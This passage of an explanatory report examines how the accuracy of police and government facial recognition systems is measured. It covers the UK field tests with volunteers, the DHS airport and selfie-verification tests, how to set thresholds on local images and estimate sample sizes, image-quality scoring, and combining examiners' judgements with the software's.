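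Noyes and Hill describe a 2018 evaluation of South Wales Police by Davies, Innes and Dawson, which includes a field test and figures from daily use. In the field test, the testers added photographs of police officers to a watchlist, the set of faces that a live camera system looks for. The system flagged these officers in 76 to 81 percent of trials. Because the testers knew who the officers were, this percentage is a true measure of how often the system found people.

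In real deployments, the watchlist held 1,200 images. Officers judged 3 percent of alerts to be correct in early deployments and 46 percent in later ones. The rise could be due to better software, a stricter threshold or more wanted people in the crowd, and the percentages can't show which.

The number of wanted people in a crowd can greatly change the share of alerts that are correct, even when the system's error rates stay the same. Suppose a system finds 89 percent of wanted people and raises a false alert for one in 6,000 others, which is close to what later British tests found. In a crowd of 35,000, it would raise about six false alerts. About 43 percent of all alerts would be correct if the crowd included 5 wanted people, and about 88 percent if it included 50.

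In the searches of custody photographs described earlier, the software rejected 60 percent of the submitted images, many of which were phone pictures of security camera footage. An officer confirmed a possible match among the candidates for 73 percent of the accepted images, or about 29 percent of all submitted images. Neither figure measures accuracy, because some suspects presumably had no custody photograph to find and officers may have confirmed the wrong face.

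### Known people in a real crowd

The National Physical Laboratory's photographs of 401 volunteers, described earlier, came from a larger field test in the summer of 2022. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reports that 405 people, most of them extras from acting agencies, walked among the public past police cameras in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, so the laboratory knew who had walked past and when for about 4,000 walks.

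The laboratory saved the video and later ran it through NEC's NeoFace, the software both police forces used. One run compared the volunteers with a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so any alert for a volunteer was false. Another run added the volunteers' own photographs to the watchlist, so a walk without a correct alert was a miss. About 132,000 members of the public also appeared in the video, but the laboratory discarded every alert for them because it could not know which were correct.

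*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the laboratory's test of a newer system on the same video. The table gives results for both systems.

| System | Threshold | Walks on which the system found a listed volunteer | Walks on which it falsely flagged an unlisted volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoFace | 0.64 | 79% | 0% |
| NeoFace | 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
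| NeoFace | 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| Apollo 4 | 63 | 83% | 0% |
| Apollo 4 | 55 | 89% | 0.17% |
| Apollo 4 | 45 | 94% | 1.20% |

Police watchlists are much smaller than the test watchlist, so the laboratory scaled the false alerts down in proportion. It expected NeoFace to raise one false alert per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000, at a threshold of 0.60 and with slightly looser rules for which faces to process. At those settings the system found listed volunteers on 89 percent of their walks. An older version, tested in police trials between 2016 and 2019, found about 72 percent and raised a false alert for about one person in 1,000, with a watchlist of 2,000 to 4,000.

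The 2022 test also allows a rare comparison of good photographs with street video, using the same algorithm and the same people. Staff took 1,143 phone photographs of the volunteers and searched the collection for matches. At a threshold of 0.66, NeoFace would have found the right person in all but 5 searches, a success rate of 99.6 percent, and the only wrong person it returned would have been a volunteer's identical twin. On the street, with a slightly looser threshold of 0.64, it found people on only 79 percent of walks. Some of those misses happened before matching, because people in a crowd hide one another from the camera. On the busiest day, with detection settings that found more faces, NeoFace found 77 percent of the shorter volunteers and 91 percent of the taller ones.

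A field test can also reveal faults that no benchmark would. In Cardiff, extreme heat broke the cameras, and staff set up a replacement without the usual adjustments. Mansfield found a much lower rate of correct alerts for the replacement camera, because faces in its video were smaller and turned further away. After he changed the software's settings to accept such faces, accuracy returned to its earlier level. Accuracy at a new site would probably be a little lower, because he chose the settings after seeing how they performed on the same video.

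### How far 400 volunteers can go

Such a test can yield very few errors. At a threshold of 55, the 3,988 walks in Apollo 4 produced seven false alerts, all from three people. The National Physical Laboratory's averages for each group imply that one woman set off five of the seven. The laboratory estimated that a watchlist of 18,000 would produce one false alert per 5,700 people. Without that woman, the estimate would have been about one in 20,000.

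Results also varied from day to day. Apollo 4 found 93 percent of listed volunteers at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July and 84 percent on Oxford Street on 7 July. NeoFace found 90 percent on 7 July and did worst on another day, so a difficult day for one system isn't necessarily difficult for another. A force that tests a system on a single afternoon could misjudge its accuracy by several percentage points in either direction.

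The volunteers were also easier to recognise than many wanted people would be. Staff photographed them in good light within a day or two of their walks, and told them to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones. A wanted person may hide from the camera, and the police may have only an old photograph. However, compressing the saved video may have made the volunteers' faces slightly harder to recognise.

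Reusing the recordings is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers again, but it gradually turns a field test into another benchmark. The laboratory has now used the 2022 photographs to test three algorithms. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that one of them ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches and made no errors of either kind at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. Perfect results like these can't show how much worse the algorithm would do on a blurred image from a shop's camera.

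### Tests at airports and with phones

The US Department of Homeland Security uses volunteers at a facility in Maryland to test whole systems, including the camera and the steps a traveller follows. The US Commission on Civil Rights, in *Civil Rights Implications of FRT* (2024), called this a promising model because NIST's tests are voluntary and give laboratory results.

According to Nextgov/FCW's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security used more than 1,600 volunteers to test the units that check identity documents at airports. Overall, photo capture and matching each succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. The matching rate was lowest for Black volunteers, at 98 percent.

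The department got worse results from a prototype that lets approved travellers pass without showing a document. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that matching worked well but the software found a face in only 88 to 97 percent of cases, so the airport security agency had staff take a photograph by hand when it found none. In tests of border systems, the lowest matching rate for any group was 97 percent. The department said it would keep monitoring those systems because it had designed the test to detect differences of 5 percent or more.

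A separate test covered systems that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, as a bank might when a customer opens an account online. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that 1,633 volunteers took selfies with three models of phone. Sixteen companies supplied systems, but only 13 systems could process at least half of the identity documents, and 12 could compare the two faces. The median system failed to match about 0.2 percent of same-person pairs, but two systems failed to match more than 90 percent.

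The department wanted a false match rate of one in 10,000 and tested whether 14 systems achieved it on the department's own images, allowing some leeway for differences between sets of images. When the impostors were random people, only five systems came within the expected range. Four had rates at least three times too high, and five had rates at least three times too low. When the testers chose impostors of the same sex and race and a similar age, only two systems were in range, and ten let too many impostors through.

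A system with too low a false match rate probably rejects honest customers that a looser threshold would accept. Only one of the 16 systems met every benchmark. In a later test of the same task, described in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, 10 of 16 systems met the minimum requirements and five met the stricter goals. The limits for missed matches and for images that a system could not process were each 5 percent under the minimum requirements and 1 percent under the goals, according to Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*. Paravision sells one of the systems, so its page is a better source for the rules than for how its product compares with others.

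### Setting the threshold on local images

An agency can check a vendor's threshold, or replace it, by measuring scores on its own images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect photographs of people with known identities, using the agency's own cameras and the kind of reference photograph it normally holds. The two photographs of each person should come from different days.
2. Run the current version of the software on same-person pairs and different-person pairs. The different-person pairs should resemble the impostors the agency expects.
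3. Sort the scores of the different-person pairs from highest to lowest. For a false match rate of one in 1,000 and 30,000 pairs, set the threshold just above the 31st highest score, so that 30 pairs match.
4. Measure both error rates at that threshold on a separate group of people.
5. Repeat the test after any change of camera, software or reference photographs.

Step 4 matters because a threshold that fits one set of images perfectly may fit the next one badly. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) describes tests of networks that match partly covered faces. The researchers set thresholds for a false match rate of one in 100 on one set of images, then measured much higher false match rates on a set of "neutral" images. They also warn that a stricter threshold that produces no false matches when it is set may still produce some later.

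The number of pairs an agency needs depends on the false match rate it wants to measure. If that rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no false matches in n pairs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ p. So 3,000 pairs without a false match are good evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, while 500 such pairs are still compatible with a rate as high as one in 170. Estimating the rate itself takes more pairs, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of false matches observed.

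The table gives the number of different-person pairs needed and the smallest group of people that can supply them if the agency compares each person once with everyone else. The first row uses 95 percent confidence and the others use 90 percent.

| Aim | False matches seen | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below the target | 0 | 3,000 pairs (78 people) | 300,000 pairs (776 people) |
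| Estimate the rate to within about 50% | 10 | 10,000 pairs (142 people) | 1 million pairs (1,415 people) |
| Estimate the rate to within about 30% | 30 | 30,000 pairs (246 people) | 3 million pairs (2,450 people) |

These groups are too small in practice, because pairs that share a person are not independent. Each of the 246 people appears in 245 pairs, so one person whose face is often confused with others could produce many of the 30 false matches, as one woman did in the Apollo 4 test.

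Measuring the miss rate can take more volunteers than measuring the false match rate. If each volunteer supplies one same-person pair, an agency needs 3,000 volunteers to see 30 misses at a miss rate of 1 percent, which is more than it needs to estimate a false match rate of one in 100,000.

The kind of different-person pairs used in a test matters as much as their number. Yevgeniy Sirotin, who presented the selfie results, said that pairing people of the same sex and race and a similar age raises the false match rate about tenfold. Biometric Update reports that he suggested an agency without data on sex, race and age could aim for a false match rate ten times lower on random pairs.

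A threshold that meets the target on average can still fail for one group. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory expected Apollo 4 to raise a false alert for about one person in 1,900 overall, but for about one in 375 Black women. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests a rate below one in 1,000 in most situations, so the system would meet that target overall but not for Black women. The estimate for Black women came from 60 volunteers and is very uncertain, but the gap is large enough to justify testing more of them.

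If same-person and different-person scores overlap heavily on the agency's images, no threshold will work, but the agency will at least learn this from the test before it buys the system.

### Reporting accuracy by image quality

An agency can also divide its images by quality and report accuracy for each quality level. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the operator would see 98.9 percent beside an easy pair and 60 percent beside a difficult one, instead of 95 percent beside both. The 60 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 10 points, because it would be based on only 100 difficult pairs.

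The agency needs a score that predicts whether the algorithm will recognise an image. Sharpness and lighting are poor guides, because an algorithm can recognise some blurred faces and fail on some clear ones. Tu and colleagues' method, TransFIRA, instead trains a second network to predict how the recognition algorithm will behave, and uses it to find useless video frames.

The method starts with many photographs of people whose identities are known and calculates the average embedding, or centre, for each person. It then measures how similar each photograph's embedding is to the right person's centre and to the most similar wrong centre. The margin is the difference between these similarities, so a photograph with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a margin of 0.1, and so does one with 0.3 and 0.2. A negative margin means that the embedding is more similar to another person's centre than to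 the right one. A copy of the recognition network then learns to predict the similarity to the right centre and the margin from the image alone, so that it can score new photographs of unknown people.

Researchers test such scores with an error-versus-discard curve (Tu and colleagues call it error-versus-reject). They discard the images with the lowest quality scores, recalculate the miss rate for the rest, and repeat this with larger shares. Suppose an algorithm misses 50 of 1,000 same-person pairs, and the tenth of pairs with the lowest quality scores contains 30 of the misses. Discarding that tenth lowers the miss rate from 5 percent to 2.2 percent (20 of 900). If the quality score were useless, the discarded tenth would contain about 5 misses and the miss rate would stay at about 5 percent.

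Tu and colleagues compared TransFIRA with 12 other quality scores. On the long-range BRIAR video, with the network trained on such video, TransFIRA's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how recognisable the images actually were (1 would be a perfect ordering), while the best competing score reached 0.50. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the area under the error-versus-discard curve, where lower is better, was 0.15 for TransFIRA and 0.25 for the best competitor. On the web images of IJB-C, all the scores gave an area between 0.014 and 0.015. Quality scores therefore seem most useful on images where the algorithm often fails, which are also the images on which a published average is most misleading.

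Removing useless frames greatly improved ArcFace's results on BRIAR, as described earlier, but the discarded cases still need a decision. In a test on security camera video, Tu and colleagues found that removing frames left some people with no usable ones. The share of correct matches that the system could score fell from 77.2 to 70.6 percent on one set and from 80.1 to 72.1 percent on the other. Overall search results became worse on the first set and did not clearly change on the second, so the researchers preferred to give poor frames less weight instead of removing them. Detectives in South Wales likewise had to deal with rejected images without the software.

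A quality score also describes only one image, but difficulty often depends on the pair being compared. Two portraits of identical twins can both be sharp and still be hard to tell apart. An agency that reports accuracy by image quality will find many likely misses but probably few of its most convincing false matches.

### Combining separate judgements

The National Physical Laboratory tested the software without the officers who review its alerts. An agency that wants to measure the accuracy of the whole process also has to test its reviewers. The way it combines their answers with the software's can change the result.

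The test on 20 difficult pairs mentioned earlier came from a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues. The best network did about as well as the median forensic examiner, and the examiners could use their professional tools. Noyes and Hill report that combining the examiners' judgements with the algorithm's gave the highest accuracy.

Suppose a rating scale runs from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same). If a person gives +1 and the algorithm's score converts to −3, the average is −1 and the combined answer is "mismatch".

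Operators who see the algorithm's answer first, as in most of the experiments in the previous section, do not give a separate judgement. In the same example, an operator who saw "mismatch" might lower the rating from +1 to −1. The average would then be −2, which looks more certain although nobody has learned anything new about the faces. If the random errors in the two judgements are equally large and have a correlation of r, averaging multiplies their size by √((1 + r) ÷ 2). Averaging therefore reduces independent errors by 29 percent, but reduces errors with a correlation of 0.8 by only 5 percent.

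The 2018 result is therefore consistent with the finding that operators with advice usually do worse than the system alone. It would support having operators record a rating before they see the software's answer, and having the software then combine the two. However, each of the 20 pairs counts for 5 percent of the test, and examiners with professional tools are not typical operators. Averaging also makes results worse when the person is much less accurate than the algorithm, as Phillips and colleagues found in a later study.

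Separate judgements are also hard to arrange at work. An officer at a passport gate knows that the software rejected every traveller it refers, even if the screen doesn't show the result. The agency could hide this by also referring some travellers the software accepted. But the imaginary gate described earlier refers about 5,000 of 100,000 travellers, so adding 5,000 accepted ones would double the officers' work and delay those extra travellers.
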